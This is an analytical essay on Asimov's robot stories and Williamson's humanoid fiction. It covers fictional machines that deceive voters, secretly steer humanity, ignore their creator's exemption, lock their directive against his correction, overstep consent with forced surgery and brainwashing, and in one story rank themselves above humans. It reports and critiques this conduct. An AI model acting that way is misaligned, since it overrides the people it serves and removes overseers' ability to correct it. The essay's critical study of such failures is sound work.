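"Evidence" applies the same idea to an elected politician, Byerley himself, a district attorney running for mayor. His opponent Francis Quinn spreads the story that Byerley is a robot, because nobody has ever seen him eat or sleep. Calvin points out that breaking one of the Three Laws would prove Byerley human, but keeping them all would not prove him a robot, since he "may simply be a very good man".

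During a speech, a heckler dares Byerley to hit him. Byerley knocks him down, Calvin tells the press that Byerley is human, and he wins the election. She later suggests to him privately that the heckler may have been a second robot, which a robot would be free to hit. Years afterward, she tells the reporter that she thinks Byerley was a robot. He had his body atomized when he died, so nobody can prove it.

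Calvin's ideal robot ruler would spare people's feelings by leaving office without revealing itself. If she is right about Byerley, he went further and deceived the voters with a staged punch. He also stayed in office for a long time. He went from mayor to Regional Co-ordinator, and in 2052 he is finishing his second term as World Co-ordinator.

Byerley, who is supposed to oversee the Machines in "The Evitable Conflict", may have the First Law built into him as well. If so, robots under the same law disagree about how to handle the same troublemakers. Byerley would outlaw the Society for Humanity and dismiss every member, while the Machines quietly move a few of them aside. Robots would also hold both the visible and the hidden power, and Calvin, who likes robots "considerably better" than people, would be the only human in the story's last conversation.

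### The Zeroth Law

Calvin states the rule about humanity in a 1950 story, but Asimov did not name it the Zeroth Law until *Robots and Empire* (1985). The web page *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* lists the revised laws, in which every older law gains an exception. A robot may not harm a human being unless the Zeroth Law requires it, and it must obey orders unless they conflict with either of the laws above. The individual's safety drops from first place to second, and obedience from second to third.

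Two robots, Daneel and Giskard, work out the law in conversation. Daneel looks exactly like a man, and Giskard can read and adjust minds. Fandomania's *The Fourth Robot Novel* traces Daneel's part in this back to the dying words of its former partner, the human detective Elijah Baley. Baley compared humanity to a tapestry and each life to a single thread, and told Daneel not to be upset by the loss of one thread.

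Daneel comes to think that if humanity matters more than any individual, as a tapestry matters more than a thread, then a law protecting humanity must outrank the law protecting individuals. This does not follow from what Baley said. Baley was trying to make his own death less distressing for Daneel, and he could do that without agreeing that Daneel may sacrifice other people.

Giskard had long been acting on something like the Zeroth Law. Giskard's owner, the roboticist Han Fastolfe, wanted the people of Earth to settle other planets. According to Fandom's *R. Giskard Reventlov*, the robot came to agree and reprogrammed some of Earth's robots to make officials friendlier to colonization. This method was subtle and did little harm to anyone.

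The real test comes when Kelden Amadiro, a roboticist with an old grudge against Earth, and his younger colleague Levular Mandamus plan to make the planet slowly radioactive with a device at Three Mile Island. In EBSCO's summary, Mandamus argues that the disaster will force people to leave and colonize other worlds, and that it will end the almost religious awe of Earth that holds the existing colonists back.

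Giskard stops Amadiro but lets Mandamus go ahead on a setting that will take 150 years to kill the planet. The robot has concluded that a slow death would be best for humanity, because people would have time to leave and would spread across the galaxy. But Gizmodo's *How Isaac Asimov's Non-Deadly Robots Got Lethal* says that Giskard, with the best of intentions, condemns countless people on Earth to misery and death.

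The decision also destroys Giskard. According to TV Tropes' page on *Robots and Empire*, the robot cannot be sure whether it has done harm or good, and its brain begins to shut down. Giskard spends its last moments passing its mental powers to Daneel.

The Machines had no such trouble with Vrasayana, because the harm to him was small and they expected the benefit soon. Giskard's choice could harm or benefit billions of people. The damage to Earth is close to certain, while the benefit depends on a forecast about thousands of years of history. Large numbers made it easy to justify removing ten men, but they don't help when nobody knows whether the total effect will be good or bad. Giskard resembles the robot in Calvin's example that kills a madman to stop him from burning down a household and may then go mad, but Giskard never learns whether the danger he acted to prevent was real.

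### Daneel's twenty thousand years

Daneel survives and keeps applying the Zeroth Law in secret for some twenty thousand years. According to TV Tropes, Daneel encouraged the creation of Gaia, a planet whose inhabitants share one mind, and hid it from the Galactic Empire. Daneel also encouraged the mathematician Hari Seldon to develop psychohistory, a science for predicting the behavior of large populations, and to set up the two Foundations that were to guide the galaxy after the Empire fell.

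In *Foundation and Earth* (1986), the politician Golan Trevize finds Daneel inside the Moon. Daneel explains that the Zeroth Law has proved almost impossible to apply. A robot can estimate an injury to a person, but humanity is an abstraction, and Daneel could seldom tell what would harm it. Daneel intended Gaia as the solution. If all of humanity became one organism, it would be a definite thing, and a robot could see whether it was suffering.

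Daneel is a servant with a rule that does not fit human beings. Instead of giving up the rule, it sets out to change human beings until they fit. It is hard to imagine a larger interference with people's lives, although no one in the galaxy experiences it as an order.

TV Tropes also credits Daneel with trying to preserve people's ability to decide their own destiny. This is partly true, because a human makes the final choice. In *Foundation's Edge* (1982), Trevize, who has a gift for being right on too little information, chooses among three futures for the galaxy: Gaia, the First Foundation and the Second Foundation. But Daneel has spent thousands of years helping to create all three, and Trevize chooses for everyone else without knowing that Daneel exists.

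### The Machines that withdrew

Asimov had already given the Machines a very different ending in "...That Thou Art Mindful of Him", which takes place more than a century after Calvin's death. Harriman tells a new robot, George Ten, that the Machines solved the ecological problems threatening society and then judged that staying would make them "a crutch to mankind". That would harm people, so under the First Law they phased themselves out.

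The withdrawal takes up one paragraph, and Harriman does not say who planned the economy afterward, but the Machines' reasoning is clear enough. The First Law is worded the same in the 1950 and 1974 stories. In the 1950 story, the Machines keep power because losing them would hurt people. The later Machines give it up because they count human dependence on them as a serious harm, and with the emergency over, withdrawing would cause less disruption.

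The First Law can therefore justify either rule or withdrawal, depending on how a Machine weighs two harms that people have no means of weighing for it. Nobody voted for the Machines' rule or for their withdrawal. Harriman thinks they were wrong to withdraw. He believes it strengthened people's fear of robots, and he later complains that humanity has lived in an "uneasy truce with nature" ever since, afraid to try anything new.

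### Two robots decide that they are human

The rest of the story is about the duty to obey. Harriman's company has two years left before the government takes it over and closes it. One objection to allowing robots on Earth is that they would have to obey anybody, including children and criminals. George Ten belongs to a new series that learns to judge whose orders deserve obedience. Harriman asks it to find a way around the public's fear of robots and lets it discuss the problem with an earlier model, George Nine.

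George Ten suggests tiny robot animals, too simple to need the Three Laws. The first is a bird that catches fruit flies and nothing else. The government is delighted. Harriman hopes that people who get used to robot birds will eventually accept robot men. He sees George Ten as a tool, like a slide rule, and gives it no credit for the idea.

The two Georges go into storage, where they whisper to each other for a month. They agree that they should obey whichever human is fittest "by mind, character, and knowledge", and that if some harm is unavoidable, the fittest should suffer least. Their designers have taught them to ignore outward appearance when they judge people. George Ten then asks which of all the reasoning individuals George Nine has met is the fittest. George Nine names George Ten, who names George Nine in return. They conclude that they are human beings under the Three Laws, and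 that they take priority over biological humans.

The Georges' mistake is to decide who is human with a test that the engineers gave them for ranking human beings. The test could show that George Ten would give better orders than Harriman, but not that George Ten is human. George Nine's brain can tell metal from flesh, but the instruction to disregard appearance overrides this ability. The robots now plan a society that will protect robots like themselves first, and the robot birds are the beginning of it. Asimov wrote that he had kept "strictly to the Three Laws" in this story, and that it was clearly about robots as a menace.

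Asimov used a cruder version of the same trick in *Robots and Empire*. According to Fandom's article on the novel, an overseer robot on the planet Solaria counts only people who speak with a Solarian accent as human, so it can attack anyone else without breaking the First Law.

### Would a narrower definition of harm have helped?

If only death and bodily injury counted as harm, Herbie could have told everyone the truth, and the Machines would have had no duty to protect people's pride by keeping secrets. But the Machines would still have had a reason to rule, because wars and famines kill people, and Byerley fears that economic trouble will lead to a final war. Calvin would need only one more step in her argument to reach the same conclusion.

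The narrower definition would also make things worse for Vrasayana. The First Law forbids a robot to harm people and requires it to prevent harm to them, so the definition affects both duties. If bankruptcy is not a harm, the Machines no longer have to keep it to a minimum. They could ruin and humiliate any number of opponents, as long as nobody was physically injured.

The engineers could instead use a broad definition of harm for the ban and a narrow one for the duty. A Machine would then be forbidden to cause any harm, even a financial loss, but would have to prevent only deaths and injuries. This would have saved Vrasayana, provided that the ban always took priority over the duty. It would also have stopped the Machine from recommending a better iodine plant, since a better plant puts somebody out of business. Nearly every decision about an economy leaves someone worse off, and a planner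 forbidden to do that would soon be in Herbie's position.

The rule could instead count only harm that is likely and fairly near. A 1 in 330 million chance of harm would no longer justify removing anyone from a job, and Giskard could not have sacrificed the Earth for a distant galactic future. But a guardian following this rule would ignore slow or improbable disasters. The ecological crisis that the Machines solved before they withdrew may have looked slow or improbable for a long time.

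Dropping the duty to prevent harm would block the second step of Calvin's argument, but it would also bring back the falling-weight loophole from "Little Lost Robot". An economic planner without this duty could detect a developing famine and not report it unless someone asked.

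## How do Williamson's humanoids take over while obeying their rule?

The humanoids in "With Folded Hands", first published in Astounding Science Fiction (1947), announce their plans by the third page, whereas Asimov's Machines hide theirs so well that Susan Calvin has to guess at them. Underhill, an android dealer, walks into the humanoids' new showroom looking for a salesman. A humanoid hands him a brochure, offers him a free trial, and tells him it is time to discuss liquidating his business. It adds that it will offer his wife a trial too. He throws the brochure on the floor and walks out unhindered.

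Underhill keeps his right to refuse the humanoids for most of the story. But that right is useful only if he has another tolerable way to live, and they leave him fewer and fewer alternatives.

### A form and a bank deposit

The next morning a humanoid is waiting at Underhill's desk with a document that would assign all his property to the Humanoid Institute in exchange for its service. It calls this "merely a legal formality". The humanoids expect to get the property whether or not he signs. When Underhill says that he intends to keep his business, the humanoid tells him, "You have no choice, really," and suggests that he consult his attorney. It also says openly that the free trials will make most people glad to sign and will ruin the market for androids.

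Most of the damage that day comes from other people's decisions. One of Underhill's three salesmen phones to quit because he now has a humanoid and "it says I don't have to work anymore". A customer wants a refund on an android that works as guaranteed, because she has seen something better. Both choose freely, and sensibly enough given what they know.

The humanoids have also sent the local bank a statement of their assets and deposited a large sum to cover their obligations in town. The cashier, who is still human, refuses Underhill a new loan and demands payment of the old ones as they come due. Nothing in the story suggests the humanoids asked for this. Any cautious banker might have done the same to a dealer facing such a rival, and Underhill was struggling to pay the bank before he first saw a humanoid.

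Underhill can still refuse to sign, and he can still try to earn a living. He spends his last cash on a stock of novelties and toys, but the humanoids give toys away. He tries to lease his premises, but human business in the town has stopped. He cannot undercut a competitor that charges nothing and needs no profit. Like Vrasayana, who was ruined by a rival iodine plant, he controls only his own answer, and refusing does not bring back his customers.

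When Underhill returns to the bank, humanoids sit at the desks. One tells him that the bank is filing for his involuntary bankruptcy, and that a voluntary assignment would make this easier. He refuses again. The judges and attorneys already have humanoid assistants, so the case takes only a few days, and then a humanoid drives a bulldozer into his building. His consent no longer matters over the business, because signing would only have saved the humanoids some time. The advice to see an attorney is also little use by now, since the humanoids are causing the firm that Sledge, the Underhills' lodger, had hired in the capital to close.

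### The trial that does not end

Late on the second day, driving home from his agency in a rage, Underhill runs a stop light. A humanoid pulls him over and says, "We are aiding the police department, temporarily." The help is temporary because the humanoids intend to make the police unnecessary "as soon as every human being is completely supervised". The humanoid lets him drive on without a fine, but asks him to drive safely until every car has a humanoid driver.

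At home, another humanoid opens the kitchen door. Underhill orders it to leave, but it explains that his wife, Aurora, has accepted the free demonstration: "We cannot leave now, unless she requests it."

This is the nearest the story comes to real consent. Aurora chose the trial, she could have gone on cooking for herself, and she can apparently end it by asking. But she has chosen for a household of four, one of whom objects, and she has seen only the benefits. In one day the humanoid has cleaned the house, given her daughter a music lesson and done her hair. Underhill tries to persuade her to send it away but gives up when he sees her tears.

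Most of the humanoids' drawbacks appear after the alternatives have gone, so the free trial doesn't let customers find them before committing, as a trial normally would. While Underhill sleeps one night, the humanoids add a second story to his house. They fit doors, windows and bath taps that only they can work. They also impose bans, each based on a real danger, though often a tiny one. They stop Aurora from cooking because stoves are hot, take away her needlework because needles are sharp, and no longer let her drive. Eventually they take her candy, because even slight overweight shortens life.

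Underhill finds her crying. She asks him whether they can ever get rid of the humanoids. One is standing at his elbow, so he says they can't. The humanoid assures her that its function is "to serve all men, forever".

Aurora asks her husband, not the humanoid, so nobody quite tests its promise to leave on request. Still, the service is now permanent rather than a trial, and this is the best place to mark the end of the household's consent. Aurora could probably have sent the humanoid away on the first evening, but she liked it too much to want to.

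The children have even less say. When ten-year-old Frank runs away, a humanoid recognizes him on the road and takes him back to school, as human police would have done. His sister Gay gives up the violin, although nobody has forbidden it, because her humanoid teachers play so well that she sees no point in practicing.

### How subtle is it?

In the first part of the takeover, the humanoids rely mostly on subtle means, such as making offers, depositing money and requesting careful driving. But they are open about their aims, and Underhill knows within a minute of meeting one that it intends to close his business. He can't stop it because each step is lawful and his neighbors are delighted.

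The humanoids later govern openly. They lock Underhill's workshop, tell him they are removing his tools, and offer him equipment for shaping soft plastic instead. They also break down a door and operate on people's brains. Their voices stay sweet throughout, which can make the story seem more like "The Evitable Conflict" than it is.

The humanoids also become less honest as they grow stronger. They use the soothing words "formality" and "temporarily", but explain almost at once what they mean by them. Their two serious deceptions, both about Sledge, come when they already control the town.

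### Why Sledge locked the rule

Some of the politicians and soldiers who survived the war on Wing IV wanted robots without restrictions so they could loot other worlds. Sledge fled from them with his best machines to an empty continent, where he built the humanoids.

The older robots each carried their own controls, so anyone who got hold of one could tamper with it. Sledge replaced them with units run by a single brain, the Central, which he designed to protect itself and the Prime Directive "from any human meddling". He stayed on for years and helped plan how the humanoids would introduce their service to other people with as little opposition as possible, so the free trials and the paperwork began at least partly with a human. Underhill, who has encountered these methods, calls them "quite efficient".

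Sledge's mistake was to lock the Prime Directive before he had seen what it did to anyone. He was probably the person least able to learn this from his own life, because he lived where there was nobody else to serve and his private exemption kept the humanoids from interfering with him. They built him a yacht, and he took it into space alone, a risk they would hardly have allowed anybody else.

Sledge learned what the humanoids were doing to people when a stranger crossed burning lava fields to shoot him. The humanoids overpowered the man and operated on him. He woke with a silly grin, no memory of the attack, and a great liking for humanoids. They told Sledge that many other people had needed surgery, drugs or hypnosis before they could be happy. Sledge then toured the planet and found "pampered prisoners", with science forbidden, alcohol rationed and every means of suicide out of reach.

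He went back to the Central to change the Directive so people could take risks and live with the results. The humanoids ignored his exemption, carried him to a ship and told him he had become "as dangerous as any man".

Under the rule Sledge had given them, the humanoids were right to stop him. The Central was built to keep anyone from altering the Directive, whether an inventor correcting a mistake or a general trying to steal an army. Sledge had given it no way to tell the two apart, and it is hard to see what would have worked, since a general could also claim to be correcting a mistake. But Sledge could have waited before locking the rule. If people had lived with the humanoids for ten years first, the generals would have had ten years to get at the controls, but Sledge would have seen the prisoners while he could still help them.

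Every attack also made the next one harder. After the attempt on Sledge's life, the humanoids decided to move the whole population off the planet. They took the attacker's net of fine wire, which had hidden him from their senses, and used what they learned from it to help shield the Central. Sledge went back three times with weapons, but patrol ships stopped him each time. He also published his physics on several worlds so that people could defend themselves. Because the knowledge was dangerous, the people who learned it needed more protection than anyone else under the Prime Directive.

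### "I do"

Sledge's last hope is a weapon on the kitchen table of his apartment over the Underhills' garage. It is supposed to send a beam to Wing IV, 109 light-years away, and fuse the hydrogen in the planet's seas, destroying the Central. Underhill builds part of the aiming device. They switch it on and look out of the window, but the humanoids keep working on a roof.

A humanoid breaks the bolt on the door, comes in and disconnects the weapon. It tells Sledge that the humanoids have known about the project all along. They let him finish because their power plants will eventually run short of heavy metals, and his invention will give them unlimited energy. Sledge had counted on the humanoids being unable to create anything new, but they got around that weakness by letting him create it for them. Calvin's Machines make similar use of the executives who disobey them.

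Sledge then collapses with heart failure, and the humanoid stands still. It explains that his exemption applies again now that the Prime Directive is safe, so it may neither help nor hinder him. The humanoids overrode the exemption when he used it to oppose them, but they honor it now, when it might kill him. Underhill gets the machine to call a doctor by asking on his own behalf, but Sledge whispers that there is no time and that he is giving up his exemption. When the humanoid asks whether he wishes to accept "our total service", he whispers that he does.

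Sledge gives the most formal consent in the story, but it is worth almost nothing. He believes that he is dying and has no other help within reach, and he never agrees to surgery because the humanoid doesn't mention it. The next day his head is in bandages, and a humanoid tells Underhill that it has removed a benign tumor that had made Sledge imagine that he invented the humanoids and disliked the Prime Directive. The operation leaves Sledge cheerful, and he thinks that whoever did design the humanoids did a fine job.

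The humanoid tells Underhill, without asking, that it will be "necessary" for him to accept total service, and he says, "All right." On the drive home from the hospital, it asks whether he is happy. Terrified, he says that everything is wonderful and adds, "You won't have to operate on me." The humanoid has not threatened him with surgery, but he has seen Sledge and understands that it could operate on him too.

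### The humanoids beside the Machines

Both sets of guardians are confident that they know best, but they differ in nearly every other respect. The left-hand column follows Calvin's account in Asimov.

| | The Machines | The humanoids |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Hide the fact that they are in control | State their aims, but lie to Sledge about his operation |
| What counts as harm | Economic disruption above all, and also hurt pride | Any bodily risk, down to a splinter, and also unhappiness |
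| Whom they protect | Humanity as a whole | Each person |
| What happens to opponents | They lose influential jobs | They lose memories and purposes |
| When they may injure someone | Minimally, to save a greater number | To prevent greater injury to another person |

Williamson's story shows what can go wrong when a rule protects each person rather than humanity as a whole. A machine that must keep each person safe has to watch everyone, even in the kitchen and the bath. The Machines have no reason to control whether Underhill opens his own bathroom door, because a fall would not threaten humanity. As far as anyone in their story can tell, they leave most of daily life alone, while the humanoids interfere in all of it.

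Both systems treat unhappiness as a harm, which leads them to different methods. The Machines can spare people's pride by keeping quiet, because few people notice a slightly biased production figure. A woman will notice when the humanoids take away her needles, so their protection is bound to cause resentment. Since they count resentment as a harm too, they end up treating it with surgery.

The humanoids' exception resembles the Machines' but is looser. Unlike the Machines' exception, it doesn't limit the injury, and a benefit to one other person is enough. Read literally, it would let the humanoids cripple one man to save another's life.

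The humanoids might have used this exception to justify operating on Sledge. If his weapon had worked, every humanoid would have stopped at once, on worlds where people depended on them for food and transport. But before the operation, the humanoid in the apartment says that the danger is over, and afterward the humanoids describe the surgery as a cure. If it is a cure, it isn't an injury and needs no exception, so a tighter exception, even one as tight as the Machines', would not have protected Sledge.

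The difference in how opponents fare also affects whether anyone can correct a mistake. Vrasayana has less money and a worse job, but he still has his memory and his grudge, so he could compare experiences with Villafranca and work out what had happened to them. After his operation, Sledge can't remember that he has anything to complain about.

### A war and a crib

McCaffery (1991), in *An Interview with Jack Williamson*, asked Williamson where his fear of benevolent machines came from. Williamson said he wrote the story just after the Second World War, when the atomic bomb was beginning to haunt people, and he had a general feeling that inventions made "with the best intentions" might turn out disastrously. The specific idea came from an abandoned fragment about an astronaut whose robot companion could stand gravity, heat and radiation that would hurt a man. The fragment made him think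 about how inferior people were to machines in many ways, and he wrote in his notes that the perfect machine would prove "perfectly destructive". In the finished story, a humanoid tells Underhill that it is naturally superior because it is metal and plastic, while his body is mostly water.

McCaffery then suggested the story was also about a child rebelling against a protective mother. Williamson agreed, though he said he had seen this only much later. He spent his first three years on a remote ranch in the mountains of northern Mexico, in a house with curtains instead of doors. His mother feared scorpions, mountain lions, kidnappers and the bulls that fought outside, and she kept him too long in a crib his father had built. He felt trapped by people he could not hate because he loved them, and was left with a "deep seated distrust of benevolent protection".

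Williamson offered this explanation in hindsight, when prompted by an interviewer. He had spent about two years in psychoanalysis and still called himself a Freudian. He is unlikely to have remembered much about the crib himself, but it explains better than the bomb does why Underhill finds it so hard to fight humanoids that cook him dinner.

Williamson had given a more political reading in 1983, when he told Tibbetts, in *Wonder's Child*, that the humanoids were a metaphor for a society that, driven by technology, limits individuals more and more. But he told McCaffery that total freedom could be as dangerous as total control, and that people had become too gloomy about scientific progress. He didn't blame his mother, either, because the house had a mud floor with scorpions on it.

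## Would a clause protecting freedom have stopped the humanoids?

Sledge never got past the patrol ships guarding the humanoids' central brain on Wing IV. In Williamson's *The Humanoids* (1949), a new group of rebels has a way past the ships and a sentence to add to the Prime Directive when they arrive.

The novel opens on a planet close to war with its neighbors. At a meeting of the president and the defense chiefs, an officer known as Major Steel strips off a disguise and turns out to be a humanoid. It calls Major Steel "a useful fiction" and says its agents have been preparing for this crisis for ten years. It demands that the spaceports open to its ships immediately, that its agents be free to monitor communications and inspect military bases, and that all weapons be handed over on a date to be agreed. In return, it promises an end to war, poverty, crime and work.

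A band of wanderers with psychic powers has already warned Clay Forester, a scientist at a secret military installation. Anders Monsen, who reviewed the novel in 2007 for the Libertarian Futurist Society's newsletter, *Prometheus*, describes what they do next. They teleport Forester to a hiding place and plan to get into Wing IV and amend the Directive. The new clause has three parts:

- The humanoids "cannot serve or defend any man except at his own command".
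- They cannot "restrain any man against his will".
- The reason given is that "men must be free".

The rebels' clause forbids interference. It would be part of the Directive itself, so it would rank higher than Sledge's private exemption, which the humanoids ignored as soon as he threatened the Directive. The clause also begins with "But", so it reads most naturally as overriding the words before it. If guarding a man meant interfering with him, the humanoids would have to leave him unguarded.

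In *Kommentar zu "Wing 4" von Jack Williamson* (1952), his commentary on the German edition, the philosopher Gotthard Günther describes the airliner autopilot as a machine that already worked this way. It took over when the pilot wished, held the course through turbulence better than a person could, and turned when the pilot gave it a new compass heading. A humanoid under the clause would likewise be more capable than its user but idle until he spoke.

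### Command, restrain, will

"Command" is a good word here because it requires more than consent. A humanoid could not start on the dishes just because nobody had objected. "His own" means that nobody can order service for anyone else. The president could not have accepted the humanoids on behalf of a planet, nor Aurora Underhill on behalf of her husband.

But the clause does not limit how the humanoids may get a command. They could still advertise, offer free trials and patiently explain to a tired man how much better he would feel. It also doesn't limit what one command may cover or how long it lasts. "Look after me from now on" would be a valid command, and so would Sledge's acceptance of total service when he thought he was dying. A person who changed his mind could presumably order the humanoids to stop, provided he was still capable of wanting them to stop.

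"Restrain" is harder to define. In the meeting with the president, the chief of staff knocks over his water. The humanoid rights the glass and pitcher before they spill, holds the glass to his lips, and then puts both out of reach of his shaking hands. Under the clause, it could do none of this for his own sake unless he commanded it. But if the president told it to keep the table dry, it would be serving the president and could move the glass, unless that counted as restraining the chief of staff.

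Anyone drafting the clause would need a definition of restraint that falls between two extremes, and the rebels do not choose one. If restraint only means holding or confining someone, a humanoid that serves one person would be allowed to rearrange everything around another. But a definition that covers any reduction in anyone's options would stop a humanoid from taking the last seat on a bus for its owner.

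Under the narrow reading, the clause does not cover economic dependence. The humanoids ruined Underhill largely by serving his customers, at the customers' own request, and nobody had to restrain him. In the novel, the defense minister mentions a law that might have helped Underhill more. It protects workers from competition by machines like the humanoids, and the minister's party has promised to enforce it. The humanoid replies that the labor vote is nothing to fear, because there will be no toil and therefore no working class.

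The clause is most effective against the humanoids' most brutal methods. In the novel, they give people who remain unhappy a drug called euphoride, which, according to Monsen, reduces them to the mental state of children. The clause would forbid a forced dose. If the humanoids regard it as treatment, it is a service that the patient did not command. If they regard it as a way of controlling him, they are restraining him against his will. The clause would forbid forced brain surgery for the same reasons.

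The word "will" is a problem once the humanoids have changed somebody's mind. A woman might ask for something to help her sleep, and the medicine might also make her more trusting. She then asks for something stronger, and a month later for euphoride. She commanded each dose, and nobody restrained her. The clause requires the humanoids to respect her will but does not stop them from shaping it, so they have a reason to shape it first.

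People who were already on euphoride when the rebels added the clause would be worse off. They would want to keep taking it, and the humanoids would be free to supply it. Withholding the drug would mean ignoring what they now want.

The rebels could define "will" as whatever the person wanted before the humanoids first treated him. This would protect Forester, but it would also hold a man to his earlier wish for a drink even if he had freely asked for help with his drinking. Someone would also need to keep a reliable record of what each person used to want, and the obvious choice would be the humanoids, because they forget nothing.

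### Children, neighbors and attackers

The clause applies to "any man", and it is unclear whether this includes children. If it does, a humanoid may not pull a toddler out of a pond without the toddler's own command, even if a parent orders it to. If children are excluded, the humanoids may supervise every minute of their lives until they grow up. By then they might be unable to imagine telling the humanoids to do anything but continue.

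Williamson's own opening shows that neither answer is good enough. In the magazine serial, *...And Searching Mind* (1948), a girl of about nine named Dawn Hall arrives alone at the gate of a military base in the desert. The police had locked her in a dark house with iron windows, and the rebels' leader, a philosopher she calls Mr. White, got her out through the walls. He is kind to her and is teaching her to use her powers, but he has also sent her to an armed base. Someone should probably have been able to stop the police, and perhaps White too, without an instruction from her.

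Unconscious adults have the same problem. If someone fainted before asking for help, the clause would make a humanoid stand by and do nothing, as one did under Sledge's exemption when his heart failed.

The clause provides no way to choose between conflicting commands, which is manageable when one person wants music and another wants quiet, but harder in a violent quarrel. If a woman tells a humanoid to defend her from a man with a knife, it may shield her, but it may not hold him, because that would restrain him against his will, so he can keep trying for as long as he likes. If she has not seen him coming, the humanoid may not defend her at all.

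Most laws about freedom allow people to restrain someone who is attacking somebody else. The rebels left this exception out, possibly because the humanoids could easily exploit it. The humanoids can find some danger to others in almost anything a person does, so the exception would let them lock up Forester for his research. A usable exception would need to specify how likely and how immediate the danger had to be.

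The omission also leaves the clause open to deletion. Sledge's lock on the central brain kept out everyone, including Sledge, but under the rebels' clause the humanoids could no longer restrain anyone who came to Wing IV to tamper with it. A general who wanted an army could walk in and delete the clause. The humanoids might still keep him out with thick walls, if a wall does not count as a restraint.

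### What the clause would have changed

The table compares the humanoids' main methods in both versions of the story with the clause as the rebels wrote it.

| Method | Would the clause stop it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Living among people in disguise | No | Lying and spying are not service, defense or restraint |
| Taking over by agreement with a government | Mostly | Nobody can command service for another person |
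| Ruining human businesses | No | The customers ask for the service |
| Taking away knives, stoves and cars | Yes | This is protection that the owner did not command |
| Forced euphoride or surgery | Yes | The patient neither commands it nor wants it |
| Mind-altering treatment that a person has been talked into | No | He gives the command himself |
| Total service for someone in despair | No | One command can cover everything |

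The clause would therefore have removed most of what makes the humanoids frightening in daily life. Aurora could have kept her needles and her stove, and Underhill could have opened his own bathroom door. But they would still have lived in a town with no human businesses and a very persuasive machine on every doorstep. Some of their neighbors would have asked for total service, and would probably have seemed happier for it.

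The clause would also have weakened the protection against war. The humanoids could no longer insist on disarmament for the sake of people who had not asked for it, or lock up a general who refused to disarm. But anyone could still order the humanoids to protect them, and the humanoids could do so by shooting down missiles, which restrains nobody. Such a guardian would be more limited than the one the president meets, but still quite powerful.

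### Frank Ironsmith

Even without a clause protecting freedom, the humanoids in the novel impose none of their usual restrictions on at least one man. He is Frank Ironsmith, a mathematician at Forester's installation who accepts their arrival calmly.

The serial, in which Forester is still called Claypool, introduces Ironsmith as a friendly 26-year-old on a rusty bicycle. He began as a clerk in the observatory's computing section, where expensive new calculating machines kept producing errors. Ruth, an expert from the manufacturer, traced the errors to the staff. Ironsmith took over and did six times as much work as the whole staff had, without mistakes. He and Ruth were close, but she married the director. The gate sergeant, who tells Dawn all this, says Ironsmith didn't seem upset and never worries about anything.

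The Prime Directive gives the humanoids a reason to manage people who are unhappy, in danger or a danger to others. Ironsmith appears to be none of these, so he needs no guarding. He also sides with the humanoids and ends up working with them against the rebels.

His freedom is part of the novel's case for the humanoids, because it suggests that they restrict only people who cannot yet be trusted with dangerous things. Forester is Williamson's example of such a person, and he is not living very freely before the humanoids come. He has ulcers and a weapons project that he cannot bring himself to leave. In one scene he feels a moment's tenderness for his tired wife as she clears the table, then forgets it as he hurries back to work.

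The larger argument is that technology has outrun human nature. Williamson basically agreed when McCaffery suggested that this was a central implication of the novel. He thought evolution had given people aggressive instincts, which nuclear weapons had made far more dangerous. Günther also believed that the mind would have to grow along with its surroundings, and that people faced with tasks beyond their abilities would become neurotic or break down. He expected machines to help by acting as artificial extensions of the brain.

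This is a serious argument for taking away Forester's missiles, but a much weaker one for the rest of the humanoids' program, which closes whole fields of study because they might cause frustration. Ironsmith's case has a similar weakness, because the humanoids decide who is mature enough to be free, and someone who hates being managed by them will look immature to them. Ironsmith may be free because he is wise or only because he does not mind the humanoids.

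### Cured or converted

The rebels' plan fails. The humanoids acquire mental powers like those the rebels had relied on, and use them on Forester. By the end he no longer wants to resist. The humanoids, as Williamson told Tibbetts, intend to take the Prime Directive to other galaxies.

A reader's review on Worlds Without End gives two explanations for Forester's change of mind about the humanoids. He may have realized that his hatred of them was a delusion, in which case they are strict doctors and the novel is about a difficult patient who recovers. Or they may have brainwashed him, in which case he has been completely defeated and is unable to recognize it.

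Williamson told McCaffery in the 1980s that he had intended the second. The humanoids would gain psychic powers and use them to "completely brainwash" people, and the ending would be tragic, told from the viewpoint of victims who believed they were happy. He admitted that this intention had not come across. He got reviews from perhaps fifty newspapers, and "no two reviewers read the ending in the same way". He called the result "ambiguous and unsatisfactory", though he had told Tibbetts in 1983 that "ambiguity is not really bad".

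Campbell, Williamson's editor at *Astounding*, is partly responsible for the confusion. Williamson wrote "With Folded Hands" without consulting him, but for the sequel Campbell suggested that people might develop psychic powers, and pointed Williamson to Joseph Rhine's experiments at Duke University. Williamson read a couple of Rhine's books and was "halfway persuaded" for a few days, but he also half believed that nothing could ever destroy a perfect machine. In the sequel he wrote, people gain a new weapon, and at the end the machines get it too.

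The magazine pushed readers toward the hopeful interpretation. Under the title of the first installment, it described the robots' rule as "precisely what man needed—though he hated it!" Monsen read the book differently, and compared the "depressing ambiguity" of its ending with that of George Orwell's *1984*.

Williamson gave his account more than thirty years later, but it is good evidence of what he meant to write. It fits his remark to Tibbetts that "With Folded Hands", which is plainly bleak, "said the same thing more effectively". The account can't show that the published ending conveys what he intended, and he did not think it did.

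The viewpoint he chose would have made that difficult in any case, because readers see the world through Forester, whose mind the machines may have altered. Forester would say that he used to be ill and now feels well whether the machines had cured him or brainwashed him.

### What Forester's approval is worth

Suppose a doctor tries a treatment that may or may not be good for people, with even odds either way. If it is good, 90 patients in 100 approve of it afterward. If it is bad, only 30 in 100 do. One patient's approval is then useful evidence, and the standard rule for updating odds shows how useful:

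odds after hearing approval = odds before × (chance of approval if good ÷ chance of approval if bad)

The approval multiplies the odds by 90 ÷ 30, raising them from even to three to one. But the humanoids keep working on a patient until he is content. If they always succeed, every patient approves whether the treatment was good or bad, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay even. Approval from a thousand patients would then be no better evidence than approval from Forester alone.

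This does not prove that the humanoids harmed him. People who recover from depression or a delusion are often glad too, and may say that they were not themselves before. Their approval is stronger evidence than his because their treatment does not guarantee it. Some patients leave the hospital cured but angry, and others decide that the treatment was not worth the side effects. The humanoids' patients would be easier to believe if even one of them were calm, clear-headed and still opposed to the Prime Directive.

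Forester's earlier objections do not settle the question either, because he was exhausted, frightened and possibly wrong. A choice made in advance, when he knew what the treatment would do and was free to refuse it, would be better evidence, but he never made one. An observer could instead ask people whom the humanoids have not treated.

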